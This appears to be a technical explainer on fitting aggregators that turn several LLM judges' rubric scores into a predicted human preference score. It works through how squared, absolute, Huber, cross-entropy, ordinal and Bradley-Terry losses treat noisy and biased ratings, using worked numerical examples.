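# Training a model to predict a latent preference score from noisy labels, and choosing the loss function

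## The problem: predicting a preference that is never observed directly

Preference modelling is the part of machine learning that tries to predict, as a number, how much people will like a piece of text or other output. It has become important because of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check a response against. Nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a letter of condolence is good, for example. Developers therefore collect human judgments on a sample of answers and fit a model to predict how people would judge the rest.

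The result is usually a reward model. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Most reward models are large language models that developers have retrained on human preferences. In another design, several language models each score the response on one quality, and a small fitted function combines their scores into a single prediction.

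### One answer, ten judges, one rating

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the chatbot replies in three sentences. The request is the prompt, x. The reply is the answer, a. Ten judges now score the reply. A judge is a language model working from a rubric, a page of written instructions that says which quality to score and what each score means. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, built a panel of this kind with a scale from 0 to 4. Their truthfulness rubric caps the score at 0.9 if any central claim is demonstrably false, and it tells the model to ignore tone and usefulness, since those belong to other judges. With scores invented for the illustration, their ten judges might rate the rug answer like this:

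| Judge | What it scores | Score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | factual correctness | 3.4 |
| Harmlessness | safety, privacy | 3.6 |
| Helpfulness | practical value to the user | 2.6 |
| Honesty | openness about uncertainty | 1.4 |
| Explanatory depth | examples, steps, context | 0.9 |
| Instruction following | doing what the user asked | 3.2 |
| Clarity | ease of understanding | 3.3 |
| Conciseness | brevity | 3.5 |
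| Logical consistency | absence of contradictions | 2.8 |
| Creativity | originality | 0.7 |

The person who asked the question reads the reply and rates it 7 out of 10. The task is to predict that 7 from the ten numbers, and then to do the same for replies that no one has rated.

The 7 is a label, y, which is a judgment that somebody recorded. The whole field assumes that behind this label there is a latent preference score, u(x, a), which is how much the person really values the answer and cannot be measured directly. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical model on the same assumption. In that model, human ratings and judges' ratings both depend on one unobserved human score for each prompt and answer, and the judges' ratings also deviate from it in systematic ways, for example with the length of the answer. The aggregator, f, is the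 function that takes the scores of K judges and returns one number, the predicted preference.

Training also requires deciding whose preference u represents. Faustino, who worked on the ten-judge system, points out that the target could be one individual's scores or the pooled scores of many. The choice matters because people differ in more than taste. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) notes that reasonable raters can differ in which properties of a text they like, how they combine those preferences into an overall view, and how they convert that view into a number. The first two are preferences and the third is closer to a measurement habit, but a single score of 7 reflects all three.

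A label can be a rating of one item on a fixed scale, such as a hotel guest's four stars, or a comparison, such as an optician's patient choosing the clearer of two lenses. For chatbots, a comparison records which of two answers a person prefers. It doesn't show whether either answer is good, but the person doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, and a rater who marks everything one point too low will still pick the same winner. Analysts usually model comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an answer wins depends on the difference between the two answers' latent scores.

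### What training minimises

Fitting an aggregator requires a loss function, L, a penalty for the gap between a prediction and its target. The obvious aim is to choose f so that the average of

L( f(J₁(x, a), …, J_K(x, a)), u(x, a) )

over prompts and answers is as small as possible, where J₁(x, a) is the first judge's score, and so on. Nobody can compute this quantity, because u is in it. Training minimises something else, the average over n labelled examples of

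L( f(J₁(xᵢ, aᵢ), …, J_K(xᵢ, aᵢ)), yᵢ ).

Suppose the loss is squared error and the aggregator predicts 6.4 for the rug answer, which the person labeled 7. The training loss is (6.4 − 7)² = 0.36. If the person actually valued the answer at 8 but rated it lower because of a bad mood, the squared error that matters is (6.4 − 8)² = 2.56, and we could not tell this from the data.

It is easy to confuse predicting the true score u with predicting the label y. Sprejer and colleagues define their loss using u, then set y equal to u for training. Faustino starts the derivation by assuming that the ground truth is known. Treating the label as the true score does little harm in Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, because the labels came from language models playing assigned personas, and a persona has no preference beyond the score it outputs. With human raters, setting y = u means assuming that labels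 match people's preferences exactly, which is usually false.

### Two kinds of error in a label

How much harm the substitution does depends on the kind of error. Collins, in *Noise*, uses a bathroom scale to explain the difference between bias and noise. A scale is biased if it always reads four kilograms too heavy, and noisy if its reading changes each time you step on it. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defined bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the error.

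For labels, the bookkeeping comes from the theory of psychological tests, which writes an observed score as a true score plus an error. Splitting the error in two gives

y = u(x, a) + b + ε.

Here ε is random noise, which averages to zero over many labels of the same answer. The same person gives the rug answer 7 today and 6 tomorrow, and a long run of such ratings would settle down. The term b is systematic bias. It depends on the answer or on the rater, and it survives any amount of averaging. A person who adds a point for length, without caring about length on reflection, will add it every time. A thousand repeated ratings then recover u + b, and never u alone. (Test theory defines the true score as the average over endless repetitions, so it would count b as part of the truth. That definition is no use to someone who wants to know what the rater values.)

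Some biases are hard to notice because they cancel in the overall average. Sprejer and colleagues simulate one they call scale compression, in which raters avoid extreme marks and compress a 0-to-10 scale into the range from 2 to 8. This raises the scores of bad answers and lowers those of good ones, so the mean rating may be exactly right even though almost every individual rating is wrong.

Judges also make both kinds of error, but their errors are far less dangerous because they are in the inputs. If the truthfulness judge scores every answer half a point too high, comparing its scores with the labels reveals the error, and the fitted function can subtract the half point. But no comparison within the training data can reveal a bias in the labels, for example if they are too high for long answers. The best-fitting aggregator reproduces that bias to the extent that the judges' scores carry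 information about length, as the conciseness and explanatory depth scores clearly do.

### Why not just take the average?

A fixed rule needs no labels, so it should be the first thing to try. For the rug answer, the mean of the ten scores is 2.54, or about 6.4 on the person's scale. The maximum, from the harmlessness judge, gives 9.0.

The maximum is easy to rule out because a single judge can decide the result. Faustino describes a panel with one contaminated judge that gives high scores to bad answers. If that panel scores safety and uses the maximum, unsafe answers pass.

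The case for using the mean is stronger. Faustino expects that with enough independent judges, their separate biases would cancel out, but it is doubtful that the judges are independent. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small language models with human raters. The models' scores correlate with the human scores at only 0.275 and 0.340, but with each other at 0.531. Both models also scored too high, by 23.0 and 9.5 points on average, so the mean of their scores would still be about 16 points too high.

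Equal weights do not even give the judges equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures each criterion's gain, which is the judge's average score on answers that meet the criterion minus its average on answers that do not. If a judge's scores move from 1 to 4 on clarity but only from 2 to 2.5 on honesty, clarity has six times the influence of honesty in an equally weighted average. Rescaling every criterion to the same gain can make the ranking worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's noise.

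The remaining option is to use the best single judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the scores of different judges and found that no judge gave the best results on every theme of a medical benchmark. But training on the plain mean of two judges produced a model scoring 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 that the same judges produced separately. In the persona experiment, the mean comfortably beat the best single judge. Which simple rule works better seems to depend on the panel and the task, and finding out requires some labels, which could just as well be used to choose the weights.

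There is decent evidence that fitted weights help, though the gains are modest. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) fits weights for six judges to human scores and lets the weights vary by example. Over ten test settings, the average rank correlation with human labels was 0.383, against 0.304 for equal weights. The strongest single judge in each setting averaged 0.341, a gap that could be due to chance. With six more settings, the advantage over the single judge was 0.039 and statistically significant. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares fitted weights on six attributes with a rubric prompt that describes the same attributes. With the same labels available to both methods, fitting did better by 1.75 to 2.8 percentage points on three models.

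### Three forms of aggregator

The simplest is linear regression, which multiplies each judge's score by a weight and adds a constant:

f = w₀ + w₁J₁ + … + w_K J_K.

*Autorubric* (2026) analyzes graded student work from a dataset that didn't record how many points each criterion was worth. Least-squares regression of the total marks on the criteria recovered those points almost perfectly for three of the four questions, with R² (the share of the variance in the marks that the fit explains) at 0.985 or above. R² was only 0.542 on the fourth question, where graders had given 13 students full marks for a correct response without ticking any of the criteria. The regression was sound, but those marks reflected something that the criteria left out.

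A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

f = c + g₁(J₁) + … + g_K(J_K).

The curve for conciseness might climb steeply from 0 to 2 and then flatten, if people dislike rambling but do not care whether an answer is short or very short. Plotting the curves shows how each judge affects the prediction. Because the model sums a separate curve for each judge, it cannot represent interactions, such as brevity counting in an answer's favour only when the answer is true.

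A small neural network can combine the ten scores nonlinearly. The version that Sprejer and colleagues use computes 32 to 128 weighted sums of the scores, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results. This flexibility makes the network harder to interpret and easier to overfit. Hashemi and colleagues train a network on a language model's answers to nine rubric questions about a conversation, with some parameters shared by all raters and some specific to each. From 741 sets of ratings by 24 annotators, it learned to predict a given person's overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4 with a typical error under 0.5, about half that of the uncorrected language model.

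All three are deliberately tiny compared with the judges, because human labels are expensive and a function with few parameters can be fitted with hundreds of them. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adds that a retrained judge needs retraining again whenever the rubric, the subject area or the underlying model changes, which is another reason to leave the judge unchanged and fit only a small mapping to its output. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) also does this, but with a single judge, and includes the judge's written rationale in the regression along with its score.

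### What people do with the score

The mildest use is evaluation. A developer scores the answers of two systems and reports which did better.

Routing uses the score to choose which model handles a request. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues for replacing one large general model with many specialised ones, using judges to measure what each does well and a router to pick among them. The ten-judge aggregator grew out of that proposal. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict the reward each model would earn before any model responds, subtract a penalty for computing cost, and send the prompt to the model with the highest result. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) describes a variant called a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and the system calls a stronger one only if a check, such as a scoring model, flags the answer as poor.

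The third use is as a reward in training. The model under training writes several answers, the score ranks them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often still set the weights by hand. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the reward is 0.5 times a rubric score plus 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for use of search. Errors in the score matter much more in training than in evaluation. If an aggregator overrates long answers by half a point, it will slightly distort a league table, but a model trained on that score for thousands of updates may learn to write long answers because they score higher.

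Anyone who builds such a system has to choose which loss to minimise, because different losses treat the same imperfect labels differently. It is harder to tell afterwards, even if the loss on fresh labels is low, whether the aggregator has learned what the person wants or only how the person fills in the form.

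## Theory: what squared error and other losses estimate from noisy ratings

The effect of a loss function is easiest to see on a single answer that several people have rated. The model must predict one number, c, for that answer. Each rating y adds a penalty L(c, y), and the best c is the one with the lowest average penalty. Any sensible loss gives the raters' shared number when they all agree, but when they disagree, the best c can depend on the loss, sometimes enough to change which of two answers ranks higher.

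### Ten raters, two answers

Suppose ten people rate two answers from 1 to 10. Seven give answer A an 8, but the other three notice a flaw in it and give it a 1. All ten give answer B a 7.

With squared error, the average penalty for a prediction c is

average of (y − c)² = variance of the ratings + (mean rating − c)².

The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best prediction is the mean. The means are 5.9 for A and 7 for B, so B ranks first. Nobody gave A a rating near 5.9.

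With absolute error, |y − c|, raising c from 5 to 5.1 brings it 0.1 closer to the seven ratings of 8 and takes it 0.1 further from the three ratings of 1, so the total penalty falls by 0.4. The penalty keeps falling until c reaches 8. In general, raising c reduces the penalty as long as more ratings lie above c than below it, so the best prediction is the median, which gives A a score of 8 and ranks it above B.

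Peter Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), proposed a compromise between the two. For an error e = y − c and a threshold δ, the Huber loss is

½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ|e| − ½δ² if |e| > δ.

A rating within δ of the prediction pulls on it in proportion to its distance, as with squared error. A rating farther away pulls with a fixed force of δ. With δ = 1, the three ratings of 1 pull A's prediction c down with a total force of 3, and the seven ratings of 8 pull it up with a force of 7(8 − c). These forces balance at c = 8 − 3/7, or about 7.57, so A is ahead again.

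Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls this value the Huber mean. He proves that it approaches the median as the threshold shrinks towards zero and the ordinary mean as the threshold grows. The Huber mean usually lies between the two, but not always. For example, the ratings 1, 6, 6, 7 and 10 have a mean and a median of 6 and a Huber mean of 6.33.

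For answer A, the Huber mean is 8 − 3δ/7 until the threshold δ reaches 4.9, where it equals the ordinary mean. It drops below B's 7 when δ passes 2.33, so A ranks first with a threshold of 2 and B ranks first with a threshold of 3.

A's score also depends on how many raters give it a 1 instead of an 8, as the table shows.

| Raters giving A a 1 | Mean | Huber mean (δ = 1) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
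| 1 | 7.3 | 7.89 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7.75 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 7.57 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 7.33 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | anything from 2 to 7 | anything from 1 to 8 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 1.67 | 1 |

Under squared error, two dissenters in ten are enough to put A behind B. Under the other two losses, A stays ahead until half the panel dissents, and then its score drops sharply. The mean also depends on how harsh the dissenters are. If the three had given A a 4 instead of a 1, its mean would be 6.8, but the median and the Huber mean would not change.

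Which of these numbers is closest to the latent preference score depends on why three people gave a 1. If the flaw is a dangerous mistake that the other seven missed, an informed person might value A at 1, and all three summaries would be too high, though the mean would be closest. If the three were accidentally shown a different answer, 8 is right and the mean is much too low. If they just have different tastes, the developer has to decide how much a minority's strong dislike should count against a majority's mild preference. The ratings are identical in all three cases, so no calculation on the ratings alone can determine which number is closest.

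### Choosing a loss on purpose

Many developers choose what their model estimates without noticing, by using their software's default loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a "best" prediction means little unless you specify either the loss or the summary you want, such as the mean or the median.

According to Taggart, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology had been asking its staff for temperature forecasts without specifying which summary it wanted. To choose a loss function, a team there wrote down two judgments about what the public would tolerate. The first was that five forecasts each off by 1°C are better than four perfect ones and one off by 4°C. The second was that an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast is better than an error of 8°C followed by one of 4°C. Absolute error contradicts the first judgment, and squared error narrowly contradicts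 the second. The team chose Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C, which agrees with both. Someone building an aggregator could ask the same questions about errors in predicted ratings.

The loss used to compare finished models also needs to match the quantity the developer wants. Gneiting simulates forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knows how the prices arise and predicts the true mean every day, while a pessimist always predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the prices are heavily skewed, with a median less than half the mean, and expected absolute error is lowest at the median. The informed forecaster has the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. Ratings are often skewed too, so if the developer wants the mean, the worse of two aggregators can have the lower absolute error.

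Squared error is not the only loss that leads to the mean. Gneiting restates a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1971. Under mild conditions, the mean is the best prediction if and only if the loss has the form

φ(y) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(y − c),

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upward. Setting φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Apart from constant multiples, squared error is the only loss in this family that depends just on the gap between prediction and label. The family also includes cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels such as a thumbs up, which therefore recovers the share of people who say yes.

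With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible aggregator, every loss in the family would give the same predictions. Real aggregators make errors, and the losses differ in where on the scale they penalise errors most, so the choice of loss can change the result of a comparison. Taggart scored manual and automated forecasts of Sydney's maximum temperature with two losses that target the same Huber mean. The manual forecasts scored clearly better under ordinary Huber loss (p < 0.001), but the automated ones scored slightly better under the other (p = 0.33).

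### Predicting the whole distribution

An aggregator can also predict a probability for every possible rating. The usual loss is then cross-entropy, which is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gave to the rating the person chose. If a share q(k) of raters choose rating k, the average loss is

−Σ q(k) log p(k) = −Σ q(k) log q(k) + Σ q(k) log [q(k)/p(k)].

The first sum on the right does not depend on the prediction. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. So the best prediction is the actual distribution of ratings, which for answer A is 0.7 on 8 and 0.3 on 1.

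Predicting the full distribution keeps the information that the mean and median discard, but ranking answers requires reducing it to a single number, and the choice of number can change the ranking even when the model and loss are the same. Hashemi and colleagues train their aggregator with cross-entropy and report the mean of the predicted distribution because they evaluate it by squared error. The mean would give A a score of 5.9 and put B first. In *Quantitative LLM Judges* (2025), Sahoo and colleagues define both a squared-error model and a cross-entropy model, and use the most probable rating as the cross-entropy model's output. That would give A a score of 8 and put A first.

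Even so, predicting the full distribution is useful. A developer can see that 30% of people would hate answer A and act on that, for example by rejecting any answer with more than a 10% chance of a very low rating. Hashemi and colleagues also found in pilot experiments that training on the full distribution gave slightly better predictions than training on squared error, even when they needed only the mean. They attribute this to the network learning more useful internal features when it has to predict the full distribution. The predicted probabilities were also accurate, in that when the model gave a rating a probability of about p, raters chose that rating about that often.

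The standard cross-entropy model has many more parameters than a linear model. With ten judges and ten rating categories, the linear model has 11 parameters and the cross-entropy model has 99, because it needs a separate set of 11 for every category but one. That is a lot to estimate from a few hundred labels. Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the categories. If the true rating is 8 and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on 7 or on 1.

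### Splitting the squared error into three parts

With judges and many answers back in the picture, the average squared error of an aggregator splits into three parts that have different causes. Let m(x, a) be the average rating that answer a would get from a very large panel, and let h(J) be the average rating of all answers that receive the same list of judge scores, J. No function of the judges' scores can predict better than h. For any label,

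y − f(J) = [y − m(x, a)] + [m(x, a) − h(J)] + [h(J) − f(J)].

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, so only the squares remain. For a fixed answer, the raters' deviations from m average to zero. Among answers with the same judge scores, h − f is constant and the differences between m and h average to zero. This assumes that random variation in the judges' scores is unrelated to random variation among the raters.

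Suppose none of the ten judges detects the flaw in answer A, and each gives A and B the same score. If the two answers are equally common, h is 6.45, halfway between 5.9 and 7. Suppose also that the aggregator has not learned h perfectly and predicts 6 for both.

| Source of error | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between raters of the same answer | average of (y − m)² | 5.145 |
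| Information missing from the judges' scores | average of (m − h)² | 0.3025 |
| Misfit of the aggregator | average of (h − f)² | 0.2025 |
| Total | average of (y − f)² | 5.65 |

Disagreement accounts for 91% of the loss, and no aggregator that predicts one number per answer can reduce that part. This limits the R² a model can reach, and studies of annotators have tried to measure the limit. Averaging several ratings into one label shrinks the disagreement term but doesn't change the other two terms.

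The missing information is a small part of the total, but it is why the aggregator cannot tell A from B. The developer would need a judge that notices the flaw, since neither more labels nor a larger network would help. More labels or a more suitable function can reduce only the misfit, the smallest term in this example. A developer who has only the total, 5.65, cannot know which problem is worth working on.

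An experiment by Hashemi and colleagues gives some idea of how much the judges' scores can leave out. Their network predicted each rater's overall satisfaction from the language model's answers to the rubric questions, and they then added the rater's own answers to every question except the one about overall satisfaction. On real conversations, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction from 0.350 to 0.717 and reduced the typical error from 0.422 to 0.289 on a 4-point scale. For redundancy, conciseness and efficiency, the language model's scores had almost no correlation with the human ones, at most 0.06.

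A better judge could not achieve all of that gain, because a rater's own answers also reveal that person's mood and habits, which the three-part split counts as disagreement. In a separate test on simulated conversations, Hashemi and colleagues gave the network only other people's answers and removed everything specific to the individual. The correlation was 0.362, compared with 0.611 when the network had the rater's own answers. Much of what the judges lacked was therefore information about the rater rather than about the text.

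### Random noise raises the cost, shared bias moves the target

The split describes how well an aggregator predicts labels. To connect it with the latent score, recall that a label is y = u(x, a) + b + ε, with systematic bias b and random noise ε. Suppose first that there is no bias. If the noise averages to zero and has variance σ², then

average of (y − c)² = (u − c)² + σ².

The noise adds σ² to the loss at every value of c, so the minimum stays at c = u. A model trained on noisy labels with squared error is therefore still trained to predict u, even if the loss is high.

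Noise makes the target harder to estimate. The error in an average of n ratings is typically σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and errors in fitted weights shrink at the same rate. Doubling the noise variance therefore doubles the number of labels needed for the same precision. For answer A, the standard deviation is 3.2, so an average of ten ratings has a standard error of about 1.0, which is almost as large as the 1.1 gap between A and B. If 30% of potential raters would notice the flaw, a new panel of ten has a 15% chance of including at most one of them, and A would then have the higher mean.

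Bias is worse because it moves the minimum to u + b. The median and the Huber mean also shift by b, because adding a constant to every rating of an answer shifts both by that constant. Cross-entropy recovers the distribution of the biased ratings.

Changing the loss cannot remove this bias. Suppose ten raters all give answer B a 7, including an unwarranted extra point for length, so u is 6. Ten unbiased raters who value B at 7 would give the same ratings, so any method that uses only the ratings must produce the same result for both panels. Because the raters agree perfectly, there are no outliers for a robust loss to discount, and disagreement, the usual warning sign of bad labels, is missing. Separating u from b requires something beyond the ratings, such as labels the developer has reason to trust or an assumption that length should have no effect.

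A bias b(x) that varies with the prompt or the answer favours some answers over others, so it is more harmful than a constant bias, which leaves the ranking correct.

### Gross errors, clipped scales and skewed noise

Robust losses were a response to measurements that mostly follow a normal distribution but include a fraction from some other, unknown distribution. Huber pointed out that even a mild departure of this kind can make the variance of the mean enormous. He looked for the loss whose estimate has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, and found what is now called the Huber loss. If no measurements come from the other distribution, the best threshold for this loss is infinite, which gives the mean. As the fraction that do approaches 100%, the best threshold goes to zero, which gives the median.

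This argument is weaker for ratings because the scale limits the size of an error. Huber's bad measurements could be arbitrarily large, but the worst possible error on a scale from 1 to 10 is nine points, so one absurd rating among ten moves the mean by at most 0.9. Robust losses should matter more when each answer has only one label. For example, a rater who reads the scale backwards can turn a 10 into a 1. If that answer also has unusual judge scores, the label can noticeably change the fitted weights, though a Huber loss caps its influence.

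Scales also clip opinions that would go past the end. Suppose five people would rate an answer 6, 8, 9, 11 and 13 on an unlimited scale. On a scale that stops at 10, they give 6, 8, 9, 10 and 10. The mean falls from 9.4 to 8.6, while the median stays at 9. Taggart shows that changing the tails of a distribution generally moves the mean but not the median, and doesn't move the Huber mean as long as the changes are more than δ away from it. Clipping lowers the mean most for the best answers, so a model trained with squared error underestimates how much better they are than merely good ones. However, if more than half the raters give the top score, the median is limited to that score too.

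Robustness can introduce an error of its own. If answer A's true value to the target group is 5.9, seven raters are too high by 2.1 and three are too low by 4.9. These errors average to zero, so the noise is unbiased, but it is skewed. Squared error gives the right value, while the median is too high by 2.1 however many people rate the answer. If the true value is instead 8 and the three low ratings are mistakes, the median is right and the mean is too low by 2.1.

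Huber proved that his loss is the best choice when bad measurements fall symmetrically around the truth. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, extended the analysis to asymmetric errors and found that robust estimates are then biased. The bias disappears in his large-sample results only because he assumes that the asymmetry shrinks as the sample grows. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, dropped the symmetry requirement and looked for estimates with both low bias and low variance. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so bias is the main concern for a developer with thousands of labels.

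Raters of chatbot answers can easily miss flaws such as a false citation or a risky instruction. Those who notice them give low ratings, while the others are satisfied. This produces a long lower tail, which a robust loss discounts. Squared error or a predicted distribution therefore seems safer, unless the developer has evidence that most very low ratings are mistakes.

### Ratings as ordered categories

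All the averages so far treat the step from a rating of 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. On a 1-to-5 scale, 1 might mean "harmful", 2 "useless" and 3 "acceptable", and there's no reason to think these are equally far apart. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that squared error penalizes predicting 1.4 when the rating is 1 exactly as much as predicting 2.6 when it is 3.

Unequal steps could change the ranking of A and B by the mean. A has the higher mean if the step from 7 to 8 is worth more than 3/7 of the distance from 1 to 7. If the steps between 1 and 7 are equal, the step from 7 to 8 would have to be more than about 2.57 times as large as each of them. The median has an advantage here, because A's median is higher than B's however the scale is stretched. But the median isn't neutral. A has more high ratings than B and also more low ones, so ranking them means trading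 one against the other, and the ranking by median doesn't depend on how bad the low ratings are.

Ordinal regression is an attempt to learn the size of the steps from data. The standard version, the cumulative logit model, goes back to work by the statistician Peter McCullagh in 1980. The aggregator produces a score s, which can be any number, and the model also learns a series of cut-offs, ζ₁ < ζ₂ < …, that divide the number line into bands, one for each rating. The rater's impression of the answer is s plus random noise, and the rating depends on which band the impression falls in. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, then

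P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

On a five-star scale with cut-offs at −3, −2.5, 0 and 2, for example, an answer with s = 1 gets one star with probability σ(−4) = 0.018. It gets at most two stars with probability σ(−3.5) = 0.029, which leaves 0.011 for exactly two. The probabilities of three, four and five stars are 0.240, 0.462 and 0.269. The two-star band is 0.5 units wide and the three-star band is 2.5, so in this model a small improvement can take an answer from one star to three, which squared error cannot represent.

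Training minimises the negative log probability of the observed rating, adjusting the judges' weights and the cut-offs together. With ten judges and ten rating categories, the model has 19 parameters, compared with 99 for cross-entropy that ignores the order of the ratings. It needs fewer because it assumes that each predictor has the same effect at every cut-off (Agresti, 1999). The model therefore cannot represent a case where truthfulness matters a great deal for avoiding a 1 but very little for getting from 8 to 9.

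Williams (2008), in *Ordinal regression models*, warns that data often violate the assumption of equal noise, and that this can do far more damage in an ordinal model than in linear regression. In linear regression, extra noise on some answers makes the weights less precise but doesn't bias them. In an ordinal model, the scores and cut-offs have meaning only relative to the amount of noise, so if people agree about simple answers and disagree about complicated ones, the fitted effects can be wrong.

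The ordinal model also has the problem of the three dissenters. With logistic noise, the pull of any single rating on s never exceeds 1, so the loss acts like a smooth version of Huber's, with the width of the bands as the threshold. Suppose the cut-offs for a 1-to-10 scale are equally spaced and we express s on the rating scale. B's best score is 7. A's is 7.43 if the bands are two units wide, 7.03 if they are one unit wide, and 6.3 if they are half a unit wide, so the width determines which answer ranks higher. The model learns these widths from all the other answers in the dataset, so the weight of a minority opinion about A depends on how noisy the ratings of unrelated answers are. I doubt that many developers would knowingly choose this rule.

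Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply the same model to graded comparisons, in which people say how much better one answer is than another. They also test a second ordinal loss, the all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every cut-off that lies on the wrong side of the score. A little calculus shows that for ratings of a single answer, the best s under this loss satisfies

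σ(s − ζ₁) + σ(s − ζ₂) + … = mean rating − 1.

The left side increases with s, so for any fixed set of cut-offs, the answer with the higher mean rating gets the higher score. B therefore gets a higher score than A wherever the cut-offs are. A model trained with this loss learns bands of unequal width, but it ranks repeatedly rated answers in the same order as squared error does because the loss weights every cut-off equally.

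When cut-offs are learned, they and the scores can grow without limit during training. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training example already falls in the correct band, multiplying all the scores and cut-offs by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. They prevent this growth by adding a penalty on the size of the cut-offs. Learned cut-offs can also compensate for some errors in the labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one level, average accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed. A uniform shift like this is harmless, but cut-offs that apply to all answers cannot correct a bias that favours long ones.

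### Noise in the judges' scores

The judges are noisy too. A language model may score an answer 3.1 for truthfulness on one run and 2.6 on the next. Random noise in the labels doesn't change the target of squared error, but random noise in the inputs systematically shrinks the fitted weights, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

Consider a single judge whose score is J = T + η, where T is the quality it should measure and η is random noise. Suppose ratings rise by β points for each unit of T. The fitted slope is the covariance of J with the ratings divided by the variance of J. The noise has no effect on the covariance, but it increases the variance, so the slope comes out as

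β × Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(η)].

If T has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, the slope is two thirds of β. A quality worth 0.9 points per unit appears to be worth 0.6, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

With several judges, some of the weight that a noisy judge loses can shift to a correlated judge. Suppose people give truthfulness a weight of 1 and do not care about logical consistency for its own sake. Both qualities have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The consistency judge is perfect, but the truthfulness judge has noise with variance 1. Least squares then gives truthfulness a weight of 0.43 and consistency 0.29, because consistency helps predict the truthfulness that the noisy judge failed to measure. Anyone who treats these weights as a description of what people value will wrongly conclude that they care about consistency for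 its own sake.

The shrunken weights are correct for predicting ratings under the same conditions, since an unreliable score should have less influence, but they become wrong when the conditions change. Suppose a developer trains on single runs of the judge in the first example and later averages five runs to reduce noise. The noise variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the correct slope is now 0.91β, but the aggregator still uses 0.67β. The aggregator should be refitted whenever the judges become more or less noisy, even if their average scores stay the same.

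## Theory: what can be recovered from noisy comparisons

Suppose the ten raters from the earlier example compare answers A and B instead of rating them. The seven who liked A choose it, and the three who noticed its flaw choose B, so A comes first, as it did under the median. Binary comparisons do not record how strongly raters prefer one answer, so the three who hated A count the same as three who found it slightly worse than B. Graded comparisons record some of that strength.

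### The Bradley-Terry model

For two answers a and b to the same prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that

P(a beats b) = σ(u(x, a) − u(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function from the ordinal model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trace the idea back to Louis Thurstone and Ernst Zermelo, and then to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who treated reported comparisons as a distorted view of a true preference.

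To fit an aggregator, let z be its score for the recorded winner minus its score for the loser. The penalty is the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a share p of people prefer a to b, and the aggregator scores a higher than b by z. The average loss is pℓ(z) + (1 − p)ℓ(−z). Its slope is σ(z) − p, so the best gap is the one at which the predicted probability equals p:

z = log[p/(1 − p)].

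For answers A and B, this is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

The loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102, and the added constant can be different for every prompt. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) therefore treats two score functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A linear aggregator trained on comparisons can learn the judges' weights but not its constant w₀, which cancels in every gap. If its scores look comparable across prompts, that is only because the formula assumes that two answers with the same judge scores are equally good, whatever their prompts. Comparisons within a prompt cannot test that assumption.

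The gap also measures agreement among people more than strength of preference. It is enormous when everyone slightly prefers a, and zero when people care intensely but split evenly.

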